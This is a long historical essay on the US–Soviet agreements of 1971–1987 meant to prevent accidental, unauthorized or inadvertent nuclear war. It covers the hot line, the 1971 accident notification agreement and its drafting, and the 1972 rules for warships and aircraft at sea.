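# US–Soviet agreements against accidental and inadvertent nuclear war, 1971–1987

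## How nuclear war could begin without a decision to start one

Between 1971 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed four agreements that removed no weapons but were meant to prevent a nuclear war that neither government had chosen. The 1971 agreement dealt with accidents involving nuclear weapons and with false warnings of attack. A 1972 agreement set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. In 1973 the two governments promised to consult each other whenever a nuclear war seemed possible, and in 1987 they agreed to open an office in Washington and another in Moscow to exchange messages around the clock.

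Three of the agreements date from a few unusually productive years. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on long-range nuclear forces, opened in November 1969 and led in May 1972 to a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The wider easing of US–Soviet relations in that period is known as détente. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met at summits in 1972, 1973 and 1974.

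### Five routes to an unchosen war

People often use "accidental war" to mean any nuclear war that nobody wanted. The term covers several different dangers, and a measure that reduces one may have no effect on another.

An accidental nuclear war, in the strict sense, is triggered by a technical failure or human error, such as a false warning or an unintended launch or detonation. For example, a bomber could crash while landing at its own base, and a weapon on board could explode with its full nuclear yield. After losing contact with the base, the government might mistake the explosion for the start of an attack and fire at an enemy that had not attacked.

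Unauthorized use occurs when someone who holds a nuclear weapon uses it without an order from the legitimate authority. It can happen without any malfunction. For example, two officers in a missile bunker, convinced that their president will never dare to act, might find a way past the locks and launch.

Inadvertent nuclear war results from deliberate acts, such as alerts or naval manoeuvres, that make some sense to the people who take them and that neither side expects to lead to nuclear use. In one hypothetical case, two smaller states are at war and each superpower backs one of them. The United States disperses its bombers to outlying airfields so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. The Soviet Union interprets this as preparation for a strike and sends its missile submarines to sea. An American destroyer follows one of them too closely, the two collide, someone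 opens fire, and within a day commanders on both sides are asking for permission to use nuclear depth charges.

War by miscalculation overlaps with this, though the fault lies in a single judgment. A government misjudges what its opponent intends or will tolerate, and acts on that misjudgment. For example, a leader might seize a disputed city because he is sure the other side will only protest, and find himself fighting a nuclear power. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came close to this pattern. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains the Soviet deployment of missiles in Cuba as an attempt to shore up deterrence when the strategic balance favoured the United States by between 7 to 1 and 20 to 1. Washington saw the deployment as an immediate threat, and Moscow had not foreseen how hard it would react.

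The SALT negotiators added a danger from outside. In April 1970 Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, called for steps against war "through provocative attack by a third party", according to a telegram that the editors quote in the notes to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970); Gerard Smith was Semenov's American counterpart. A provocative attack is a nuclear attack by a third country that draws the superpowers into war. Such a country might fire one missile from a submarine in the Atlantic at an American port, and Washington, unable to tell whose it was, might blame Moscow. Scholars call the result catalytic war, and Kobe (1962), in *A theory of catalytic war*, was already treating it as a subject for formal theory eight years before Semenov spoke. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, adds a motive: a weak nuclear state sets stronger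 ones fighting in order to gain relative to them. (The term has since drifted. In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), "catalytic" war begins when a state uses nuclear weapons because non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence, or that of an ally it has promised to defend.)

Provocative attack differed politically from the other dangers because any joint plan against it would be aimed at another country. Nixon, at least, had no doubt that this country was China. In June 1970 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, reported to him that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to restrict missile defences to those needed against "third country attacks". The U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that Nixon wrote "very significant! China." next to this passage.

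Real events do not always fit one of these types. During the Cuban crisis, American warships dropped depth charges and hand grenades near Soviet submarines to signal them to surface. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan 2019) recounts that the Soviet crews did not always understand the signal. One captain told an officer to ready the submarine's nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not suspect was on board. By some accounts, he could not reach the General Staff and held back only after talking with his fellow officers. Historians still dispute whether he needed an order from Moscow. If he did, firing would have been unauthorized use; otherwise, he would have been acting within his powers against what looked like an attack, and the war that followed would have been inadvertent. Stricter control over the torpedo addresses the risk of unauthorized use, while preventing inadvertent war calls for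 a signal that both navies recognise.

A launch on a false warning is just as hard to classify, because a machine makes the error but a person gives the order. Wan uses this case to argue against any simple division between intentional and inadvertent use, and the National Academies treat it as a separate category, "misinformed" war. The negotiators of 1971 dealt with false warnings and accidents together, which suited their purpose because in both cases one side needs to learn quickly that no attack is under way.

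### Why the danger looked real by the late 1960s

A bomber took hours to fly between the two countries, and its crew could turn back. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time or less. The defender had to detect the launch, check that the detection was genuine, find the head of government and get a decision before the missile arrived. A wrong decision was final because nobody could recall a missile after launch. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Miscalculation* gives this warning about present-day forces, and it applied equally to the missiles of 1969.

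Both countries also had many missiles. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1972 and another 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, according to Barnaby, Haagerup and colleagues (1972), *European Security, SALT, and U.S.-European Relations*. American officials put the Soviet land-based force at 1,618, including launchers still under construction.

Both sides feared that a surprise attack would destroy these forces before they could use them, and the obvious protection was to keep a large part of them ready for use at short notice. In *Accidental War*, an essay from the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller argued that a government that scatters its weapons, hardens their shelters and holds them all at constant readiness cannot also fit each one with a safety device that immobilises it until the minute it is needed. They expected the risk to multiply as the arsenals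 grew. They were too pessimistic about safety devices, because during the 1960s the United States began to put coded locks on some of its weapons. But while a coded lock stops a rogue officer, it does not stop a president who has the code and believes a false report.

Several times in the 1950s, warning systems indicated a large-scale attack when, as Sokov and colleagues put it, "nothing of the kind was happening". Radar could pick up a harmless object, a computer could fail, or an operator could misread a display. The shorter the time for a decision, the less chance anyone had to find the mistake.

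American efforts concentrated on four scenarios, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*: unauthorized use, a mechanical failure that causes a detonation, a false warning, and a misreading of events that escalates in a crisis. In 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced a limited missile defence, and the main official reason was a possible Chinese attack. The administration also wanted protection against an "improbable but possible accidental launch", in the words of an account in Russian Life (2007). Soviet officials had voiced worries about accidental war since the 1950s.

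### The hot line

The Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could communicate. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first settlement message, which was about 3,000 words long, and a second, tougher message arrived before the White House had finished its answer. Pressed for time, both leaders used the news media to state their positions.

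The idea of a direct link slightly predated the Cuban missile crisis. In April 1962, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government, and in July the Soviet Union made a similar proposal. But the Soviet proposal was inseparable from a plan for general and complete disarmament, so it could not advance ahead of that plan. In December, two months after the crisis, American diplomats offered a list of measures, including the link, that the two countries could adopt one at a time. They wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, chiefly a military crisis that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but saw no need to specify every such situation in advance.

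On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up the Direct Communications Link, which went into service that August. It was a pair of teleprinter terminals, not the red telephone of popular culture. A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve. Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Written messages can help in a crisis because translators can work from the text and a leader can consult advisers before replying. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 the Americans used the link to explain their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean so that Moscow would not misread them, and it was used again during the war of 1973.

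The hotline cable between Washington and Moscow ran through four other countries and could break at many points. On 30 September 1971, the day they signed the agreement on nuclear accidents, the two governments also agreed to add two satellite circuits. The annex to this second agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, required the Americans to provide one circuit through the Intelsat system and the Soviets to provide the other through their Molniya II satellites. The new circuits did not start working until January 1978. The two governments then closed the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup.

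President Ronald Reagan proposed the next improvement to the hotline in May 1983, and the two governments agreed to it in an exchange of notes on 17 July 1984. Facsimile machines came into operation in 1986. They could send pictures as well as text, and they sent a page far faster than a teleprinter. Reagan argued that maps and other graphics could play "a crucial role" in clearing up certain misunderstandings (Reagan Library, 1984). This is plausible for disputes over where an aircraft had flown or which way a fleet was heading, because these are laborious to settle in words.

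These changes made the link faster and harder to cut, but they did not oblige anyone to use it. Under the 1963 memorandum, a government had no duty to report that its weapon had gone off by mistake, or to ask about something strange on its radar. The link also depended on the other side answering. Sokov and colleagues give recent examples of governments failing to answer or to call. The Russian defence ministry refused American calls for several months after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In the same year, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistani territory and did not call Pakistan, although a line existed.

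Even leaders who are eager to talk can pass on only what they know, and in the first minutes after an accident they may know very little. The other side cannot check the message, and a government that really was attacking would have every reason to send the same reassurance. A line between heads of government is also of no use to two ships' captains on a collision course, who need rules that they both already know.

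### Measures that leave the weapons alone

Specialists call agreements like the hot line confidence-building measures. These measures make a state's conduct easier to read or predict without changing the number or type of its weapons. Arms limitation agreements cap, cut or ban the weapons themselves. The SALT agreements of May 1972, for example, allowed the United States at most 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union at most 950 on 62, and limited each to 100 interceptor missiles around its capital. Barnaby and colleagues, writing a few months later, clearly separated the two agreements of September 1971 from arms limitation. They judged the 1971 agreements technical and subsidiary, and thought the two governments could have reached them without SALT.

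The line between confidence-building measures and military restrictions is less firm than the definitions suggest. When Semenov raised accidents and provocative attack in April 1970, the only concrete measure he mentioned was a geographic limit on missile submarine patrols. Such a limit would count as confidence-building because it would leave every submarine and missile in service. But it could also keep a fleet out of missile range of its targets, which is in effect a military restriction. None of the four agreements went that far. The table lists what each required.

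| Agreement | Date and signatories | Duty | Events covered | Channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | 30 September 1971, Washington; Secretary of State William Rogers and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko | To notify the other side, and to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use | Unexplained incidents with a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war; planned missile launches beyond national territory towards the other side | Hot line for urgent messages; any channel, including diplomatic ones, for the rest |
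| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972, Moscow; Secretary of the Navy John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov | To follow rules of conduct | Encounters between warships and military aircraft on and over the high seas | Signals between ships; naval attachés for reports of incidents |
| Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement | 22 June 1973, Washington; President Richard Nixon and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev | To consult urgently | Situations that appear to carry a risk of nuclear war between the two, or between either of them and another country | None specified |
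| Agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 15 September 1987, Washington; Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze | To keep a permanent channel open | Notifications under other agreements, missile launches among them; voluntary "goodwill" messages | Direct link between the two centers |

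## Telling the other side about an accident: the 1971 agreement

The Accidents Measures Agreement, the earliest of the four, has nine short articles, which the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) prints in full. Where the negotiators could have set a number, they mostly chose a phrase that lets each government judge for itself. The agreement sets no deadline in minutes, no distance and no size of explosion.

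### What the articles require

In Article 1 each government undertakes "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary," its existing safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of the nuclear weapons under its control. These include technical safeguards, such as coded locks, and organizational ones, such as a rule that nobody may handle a weapon alone. The phrase "as it deems necessary" lets each government decide whether to improve its safeguards, but it is unclear whether a government may also decide how far to maintain them or must keep them from decaying. Under either reading, neither government may inspect the other's safeguards or hold them to a common standard, and a government that was satisfied with its safeguards in 1971 could sign without changing anything.

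Article 2 contains the central duty, which is that the two governments must notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" and that "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The word "possible" makes the duty broad, because a government need not wait until it knows that a weapon has exploded. The requirement that the incident could lead to war narrows the duty. The government that knows about the incident decides whether it meets this requirement, and may have good reasons to keep the incident secret.

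The government whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does any damage. For a bomb in a wrecked aircraft, this means sending a disposal team. Stopping a missile in flight would take a self-destruct device that the launching side could trigger by radio, but the agreement does not require either side to install one.

Article 3 requires a government to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The risk test applies here too. Interference matters because an attacker would want to blind the radars first, and an ordinary cable fault can look much like interference to operators in a bunker.

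This duty is harder to carry out than the one in Article 2. Officers who see objects on a screen have half an hour at most to decide whether the objects are real. Any message describing them also reveals something about what the radar can detect. And if the attack is genuine, the attacker learns from the message that the defender has noticed it.

Article 4 requires each government to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will extend beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country. This duty does not depend on a judgement of risk, so officials have much less to argue about. But few launches fit the description. The Soviet Union mostly tested its long-range missiles across its own territory, firing them to the Kamchatka peninsula, and American test missiles from California flew south-west to an atoll in the Pacific. The wording also fits submarine launches poorly,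 since a missile launched from the open ocean is outside national territory from the start. The article does not set a minimum notice period, so "in advance" could mean a month or an hour. A 1988 agreement widened the duty to give notice.

Article 5 requires each government, in "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", to act so as to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions. Each may also send or request information when, "in its view", the risk of war warrants this, but the article does not require the other to answer. Article 5 is wider than Article 2 in one respect, because a "nuclear incident" need not involve a weapon that might detonate, so the theft of a warhead would arguably qualify.

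Under Article 6, the governments make "primary use" of the hot line when a situation needs prompt clarification, and otherwise use any channel they like, including their embassies. Article 7 provides for consultations on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments, but only "as mutually agreed", so neither side can insist on a meeting. The last two articles give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature, so it did not have to wait for a Senate vote.

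### A missing aircraft

An invented case shows how much these phrases leave open. One night in January 1975, an American transport aircraft is carrying two nuclear bombs to a base in Turkey. It strays north in a storm, loses radio contact and crashes into the Black Sea 150 kilometres from the Soviet coast. The conventional explosive in one bomb goes off on impact, but there is no nuclear explosion. A Soviet missile-warning radar tracks an object for forty seconds and then loses it. The crew of a fishing boat reports a flash by radio.

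An hour later, officials in Washington know that the aircraft is overdue and what it was carrying, but they do not know about the radar or the fishing boat. Officials in Moscow know about the radar track and the flash but have never heard of the aircraft.

Officials in Washington first argue over the words "possible detonation". The weapons engineers are confident that a crash cannot produce a nuclear explosion, so a lawyer concludes that Article 2 does not apply. A colleague replies that the agreement does not define "detonation", and that a bomb whose explosive may have blown up has possibly detonated in the ordinary sense of the word. They then discuss whether the crash could create a risk of war, but that depends mainly on what Soviet operators have seen, which nobody in the room knows. There are also solid reasons to keep quiet. A message would reveal to Moscow that two American bombs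 are lying on the seabed within easy reach of Soviet divers, and it would embarrass Turkey.

In Moscow, the duty officer turns to Article 3. A missile warning system has detected an unidentified object, which meets the first half of the article's condition. But a single object on one radar, with nothing following it, does not look to him like a risk of nuclear war. If he is wrong and it is the first of many, his superiors will want to spend the next few minutes alerting their own forces, and drafting a message to the Americans will be a low priority.

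If both governments send a notice, they will have the whole story within the hour. But each has to apply the risk test knowing only its own half, and both can decide in good faith that they have nothing to report. Under a rule without the test, such as a duty to report every aircraft lost with a nuclear weapon on board, Washington would have known at once that it had to send a notice. The drawback is that both governments would have to report every such loss, including those the other side would never have noticed.

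Article 5 also lets the Soviet officer ask Washington for information. Washington would have no duty to reply, but it would have to avoid actions that Moscow could misread. This might mean holding back the ships and aircraft it was about to send into the Black Sea to look for the bombs. If Washington decided that nothing needed prompt clarification, it could comply with Article 6 by sending a note through the embassy the next morning.

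Still, the agreement changes the argument inside each government over whether to report an accident. An American official who wants to tell Moscow can point to a signed commitment, and a colleague who would rather say nothing has to explain why it does not apply. Before 1971, the official who wanted to tell Moscow had to justify doing so, because the hot line memorandum did not require either government to report anything.

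### From Helsinki to Vienna

The Soviet Union had originally wanted more than this. The first SALT session, in Helsinki, ended shortly before Christmas 1969. On 23 December Kissinger sent Nixon a speculative paper on Soviet policy, reprinted in the U.S. Department of State's *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East* (2006). According to the paper, the Soviet negotiators had been reserved and had mostly let the Americans make the first moves. They were plainly worried about Safeguard, the American missile defence programme, and had hinted that they would like "a fairly simple agreement" early in the next phase.

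Accidents were an obvious subject for a simple agreement. The delegations had already begun discussing them alongside the main negotiations, and these early talks were encouraging, according to the U.S. Department of State.

When the delegations met again in Vienna in April 1970, Semenov's call for steps against provocative attack came last in a longer list. He also wanted courses of action in case of an accidental or unauthorized launch, and "organizational and technical measures" to guard against one. The two countries were to take these measures "jointly and individually", according to the telegram quoted in the notes to Smith's letter.

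Semenov's words "organizational and technical" reappear in Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, where they describe safeguards that each side maintains for itself. The courses of action he listed for after a launch correspond roughly to the duties in Article 2 to notify and to render the weapon harmless. The agreement omits his word "jointly" and his mention of provocative attack.

The Americans were comfortable with notification, in which one side sends the other a message, but much less comfortable with joint measures, such as a shared warning centre or a common drill for stopping a stray missile. Each government could guard its own missiles without learning anything about the other's, but a joint measure would require officers to show their opponents how their systems worked and, eventually, where the gaps were. It would also look to allies and enemies as if the two superpowers were running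 part of their nuclear forces together.

The accident question stayed on the agenda that spring despite tension over Cambodia, which American troops entered at the end of April. On 4 May Kissinger told Nixon about a conversation at the Soviet embassy with Georgy Arbatov, whom he described as close to Brezhnev. Arbatov had said that Moscow would not break off SALT but might have to if the bombing went on. Two days later the Soviet delegation harshly criticised the American proposals on strategic weapons. Smith attributed this partly to anger over Cambodia but more to ordinary negotiating tactics. He told Nixon that his delegation would present its views on accidents, unauthorized launches and provocative attack the following week, so the Americans were still treating the three as a single question at that stage.

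### The clause against a third country

They soon stopped treating them that way because of China. The Soviet Union and China had once been allies, but their troops had fought on the border in March 1969, and China had had nuclear weapons since 1964. Kissinger's paper of December 1969 reported that some observers saw a close connection between SALT and Moscow's simultaneous talks with the Chinese. These observers thought Moscow was using the prospect of a deal with Washington to put pressure on Peking, and that the Chinese had countered by reopening their talks with the Americans in Warsaw. The paper also suggested that Moscow might see SALT as "a kind of reinsurance" against an American reaction if the Soviet Union took punitive measures against China.

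The paper was explicitly speculative and warned against seeing a grand design in Soviet moves that were probably largely improvised. But the White House was already guarding its contacts with China closely. Under President Lyndon Johnson, the State Department had routinely given the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, detailed records of the Warsaw talks to calm Soviet suspicions. When the talks were about to resume in December 1969, Smith and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, proposed telling Dobrynin before the news became public. Nixon ruled that nobody should tell him under any circumstances. If Dobrynin asked, officials were to "respond with nonchalance" that the talks concerned matters of mutual interest, according to a memorandum in the U.S. Department of State volume.

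Nixon was unlikely to join Moscow in a policy against the Chinese when he would not tell Moscow that he was talking to them. In June 1970, Dobrynin and Kissinger discussed the limited agreement that Moscow had in mind aboard the presidential yacht *Sequoia*, and Nixon wrote "China" in the margin of Kissinger's report of the conversation. The passage he marked concerned missile defences against third countries, not the accident talks, but it shows how he generally read Soviet references to third countries.

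Semenov then put the idea in a note, which he handed to Smith at a concert in Vienna. On 9 July Kissinger raised it with Dobrynin at the White House. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* gives Kissinger's account of the meeting. Kissinger had written a book about the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference that redrew the map of Europe after Napoleon, and he congratulated Dobrynin on how well Semenov had learned its tactics. He said the note seemed almost to suggest a form of US–Soviet alliance against any country that had engaged in provocative acts. Neither man mentioned China by name in the passages on SALT.

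Kissinger then said that Washington was studying the technical means of notification and that he expected no undue problem with them. He saw more difficulty in some of the cooperative arrangements in the Soviet proposal, because they would significantly change the postwar international order.

Dobrynin's reply was ambiguous. He said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording and that he had doubted it himself because people might read too much into it. He added that the clause would not be a sticking point if the Americans wanted an agreement without it. Yet he also described an agreement on provocative attack as "the major political fact" for Moscow, whatever happened to the individual clauses.

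These remarks would be consistent if Moscow cared less about what the two countries would do to a provocateur than about having Washington acknowledge a common interest against one. Mild wording would have been enough for that, and China would have understood it. Or Dobrynin may simply have been trying to rescue a deal. Later in the conversation, Kissinger told him that the United States would not accept limits on missile defences without limits on offensive missiles. Dobrynin asked why they should not settle for a partial accord after all, and repeated that Moscow would drop any offending clauses from the part on accidental war, since these were not matters of principle. Kissinger answered that the clauses were not the issue. The second explanation fits the conversation better, although the first accounts for why the Soviet delegation had raised provocative attack in April and again at the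 concert.

Kissinger did not flatly refuse to discuss the idea, either. Towards the end he told Dobrynin that Nixon had read Semenov's paper with the greatest care and thought its political side the most significant. He said that a matter of such importance did not belong in SALT and that the two governments should handle it at a higher level. He linked this to a procedure he had suggested in April for reaching an understanding on fundamental issues. Dobrynin evaded the point, saying he had thought Cambodia had ended that concern, and offered to talk about the Middle East.

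The provocative attack proposal was dropped from the accident talks without a formal rejection. The Americans thought it too political for a technical agreement, and the Soviet side had already said that it would give up the wording. In July 1971, when the accident agreement was nearly finished, Nixon announced that he would visit China, which made a revival of the proposal less likely.

### What was left for the working groups

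The two SALT delegations left the remaining questions to two working groups of specialists, one on the exchange of information after a nuclear incident and the other on improvements to the hot line. By the summer of 1971, according to the U.S. Department of State, they had resolved the major substantive issues, and the delegations sent both drafts to their governments. Although the United States had refused to conclude an agreement on missile defences before one on offensive missiles, it accepted an agreement on accidents before either. Rogers and Gromyko signed it in Washington on 30 September, almost eight months before the SALT agreements on weapons.

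The agreement still refers to third countries. Its preamble includes an assurance that it "is in no way contrary to the interests of any other country". This is a standard diplomatic courtesy, but it was of particular interest to Chinese readers after the exchanges of 1970. Article 2 refers to third countries less obviously, by covering an unexplained incident involving "a nuclear weapon", whoever owns it. If a missile from an unidentified submarine destroyed an American port and Moscow learned something about the explosion, it would have a duty to notify Washington, even though the weapon was not Soviet. If Article 2 did not apply, Article 5 would still allow Washington to ask Moscow about the explosion.

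The agreement therefore covers the information part of the provocative attack problem but includes no promise to act against the culprit. Such a promise would go beyond preventing accidents and align the two governments against a third country. They would have to agree on what counts as provocation, who was responsible, and how to respond. If Moscow blamed China for the lost port, Washington would have to accept the Soviet claim or quarrel with its new partner in the middle of a crisis. If Soviet forces attacked Chinese nuclear sites and called it a response to provocation, Moscow could cite the promise as a reason for the United States to help, or at least to stand aside.

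Such a promise would also have effects long before anyone fired a missile, because Chinese planners would have to assume that in a confrontation with Moscow they might face Washington as well. A duty to report a lost bomber has no such effect on anyone outside the agreement, so the two superpowers could accept it without first settling their views on China.

The Soviet position had some merit, since a joint threat of punishment might have discouraged a third country from trying to set off a catalytic war. But the immediate danger in a catalytic attack is that the victim blames the wrong country. A quick and credible message reduces that danger, while a plan to punish the attacker doesn't help until the victim knows who the attacker is. The information provisions probably provided most of the safety benefit while doing far less political damage.

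### The common understanding of 1985

In June 1985, US and Soviet representatives signed a "common understanding" on the 1971 agreement, a record of how both sides interpreted the text they had already signed. They signed another on the treaty that limited missile defences. Both were signed at the end of a two-month session of the Standing Consultative Commission, which was set up in 1972 and met in Geneva to review how the SALT agreements were working.

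American officials presented the two documents as steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. However, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* quoted an anonymous official of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as saying that they "break no new ground". The official's only example was that the two sides had "clarified" some terminology in the missile defence treaty. If that description was right, the understanding on accidents created no new duty, and each government still decided for itself when an incident could create a risk of war.

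## Rules for ships and aircraft at close quarters: the 1972 agreement

The 1971 agreement dealt with rare events that one government might know about and the other might not. At sea, American and Soviet crews met almost every day, usually in plain sight of each other, and they took many of their risks deliberately.

### The encounters of the 1960s

Until the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy was mainly a coastal force. Its commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, then turned it into an ocean-going fleet that sailed to the same trouble spots as the Americans. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, cites David Winkler, who has written two books on the confrontations between the two navies. Winkler attributes them to the Soviet build-up, the war in Vietnam, and the short distances at which the two fleets now operated.

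Pilots flew low over the other side's ships. Captains "shouldered" other ships, running alongside and pushing them off course by bumping them or threatening to. Crews also simulated attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at a ship or by flying towards it as a bomber would. To the ship's crew, a simulated attack from the air looked like a real one until the aircraft turned away without dropping anything.

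Aircraft carriers attracted much of this attention. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while its aircraft take off and land, so one ship crossing its bow can stop the flying and leave pilots in the air short of fuel. Nobody could order the other ship to leave, because ships of all countries may sail on the high seas.

On 10 May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker was helping to screen the carrier USS Hornet in the Sea of Japan when a Soviet destroyer tried repeatedly to get past. One observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards, two of them within fifty feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation. At 11.06, with the Soviet ship about thirty-five feet away and still closing, the officer of the deck sounded the collision alarm. *The Walker Incident*, an account from another of Hornet's escorts, reports that Soviet ships scraped Walker's hull twice during those days,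 causing negligible damage and no casualties.

Senator John Tower thought the episode showed either "a very stupid Soviet sea captain" or a deliberate attempt to cause an international incident. US officials could not easily find out which, and they may not even have known which ship was involved. The Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* argues that the US Navy named the wrong destroyer and that captions and histories have repeated the mistake ever since.

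A year later, on 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes over the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea. It crashed into the water while attempting another, killing the whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) opens with this crash. The Americans on deck knew that nobody had fired, but Soviet commanders ashore would at first have known only that one of their bombers had disappeared beside an American carrier. Such a difference in what the two sides knew could start an inadvertent war.

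### From proposal to signature

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, or in April, according to Winkler's doctoral thesis, *Cold War at sea*. The Soviet government did not accept until November 1970, after another collision that April between a Soviet warship and an American destroyer. Soviet officials apparently feared that a rash act by a young and inexperienced officer might start a confrontation between the superpowers.

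Washington then spent most of a year preparing for the talks. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), dated 19 February, ordered a study of the issues, particularly the "military and intelligence factors involved". A presidential decision memorandum on the talks followed on 26 May, according to the *NSDM List*. The Americans wanted fewer collisions but also wanted to keep watching the Soviet fleet from nearby.

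Sources disagree about when the first round opened in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists gives 1 October 1971. Moss places it in the week when the two governments announced that Nixon would visit Moscow, an announcement the State Department's Office of the Historian dates to 12 October. The later date is more likely because each round lasted nine days, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, so talks that opened on 1 October would probably have finished before the announcement.

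John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation. At the end of the round the two chairmen signed an understanding *ad referendum*, so neither government was bound until it approved the text. With *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971) sent Kissinger a draft report to Nixon, which said the text met all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviet side had agreed to postpone the subjects Warner had no authority to discuss, mainly encounters between aircraft. Warner expected Moscow to withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with them.

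Sonnenfeldt, who worked on Kissinger's staff, favoured going on but first wanted a further study to make sure that the American position would protect "our operational and intelligence interests". Kissinger (1971) ordered the study a week later in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*. It was to cover American aircraft flying near Soviet aircraft and ships, and to recommend whether the result should be an agreement between governments or only an understanding between the two navies.

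The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists dates it to 17 May, probably the closing day, since nine days of talks starting then would have run until the signing. Warner, by now Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May, during the summit. It was an agreement between governments and came into force immediately.

### The dispute over fixed distances

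The Soviet delegation wanted to set fixed minimum distances. A destroyer, for example, might have to stay at least 500 metres from a carrier, and an aircraft above a stated height when it passed over a ship. Each side could then use radar to tell whether the other had broken the rule. The Americans refused and insisted on general standards of conduct based on the international rules for preventing collisions.

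The United States had good reasons to refuse a fixed minimum distance. Captains might treat it as permission to approach that close, and the two navies would argue over measurements taken from moving ships. A distance large enough to protect a carrier would also have kept American intelligence ships away from Soviet exercises. In *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, Lacy (1991) makes the broader American objection that lines drawn in the ocean favour the weaker navy because the stronger one gives up more freedom of movement.

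The Soviet side gave way in return for a promise to revisit the question. Article X set up a committee to examine whether fixed distances would be workable and to report to the first review. The committee met, but the two governments never agreed on any figures, so captains had to judge for themselves what phrases such as "well clear" meant. Sailors were used to that, because the ordinary collision rules also rely on judgement, and years of practice and court decisions have given their terms a fairly settled meaning.

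The dispute still matters for pilots, who have less shared practice to rely on. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. An aircraft at that speed covers 200 yards in about seven-tenths of a second. American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend his ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and Moss asks at what point such a pass would count. He suggests that the two countries should now consider fixed distances for aircraft, since radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure and modern sensors make such close passes unnecessary. Russian officials still favour the idea. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, then chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained in 2016 that the agreement did not specify "the distance of approach".

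### What the crews must do

Article II requires both governments to instruct their captains to follow the letter and the spirit of the international collision regulations. Under the regulations, which ship must give way depends on the ships' relative positions, so a captain who wanted to harass a carrier could place his ship where the carrier had to turn. The word "spirit" rules out this tactic, which follows the letter of the regulations but creates the danger they are meant to prevent.

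Article III sets rules for the situations that had caused trouble. Ships near each other must stay well clear, and they must not hinder the movements of the other side's formations. They must take particular care around ships that are launching or recovering aircraft or taking on supplies at sea. Formations must not manoeuvre in the internationally recognised lanes that separate heavy traffic. A ship may keep another under surveillance, but it must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is following.

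The same article bans simulated attacks. According to Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. They also may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto their bridges, where a searchlight can blind the officers steering at night. Article IV similarly requires aircrews to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach, and prohibits simulated attacks from the air, aerobatics over ships, and dropping anything hazardous near them.

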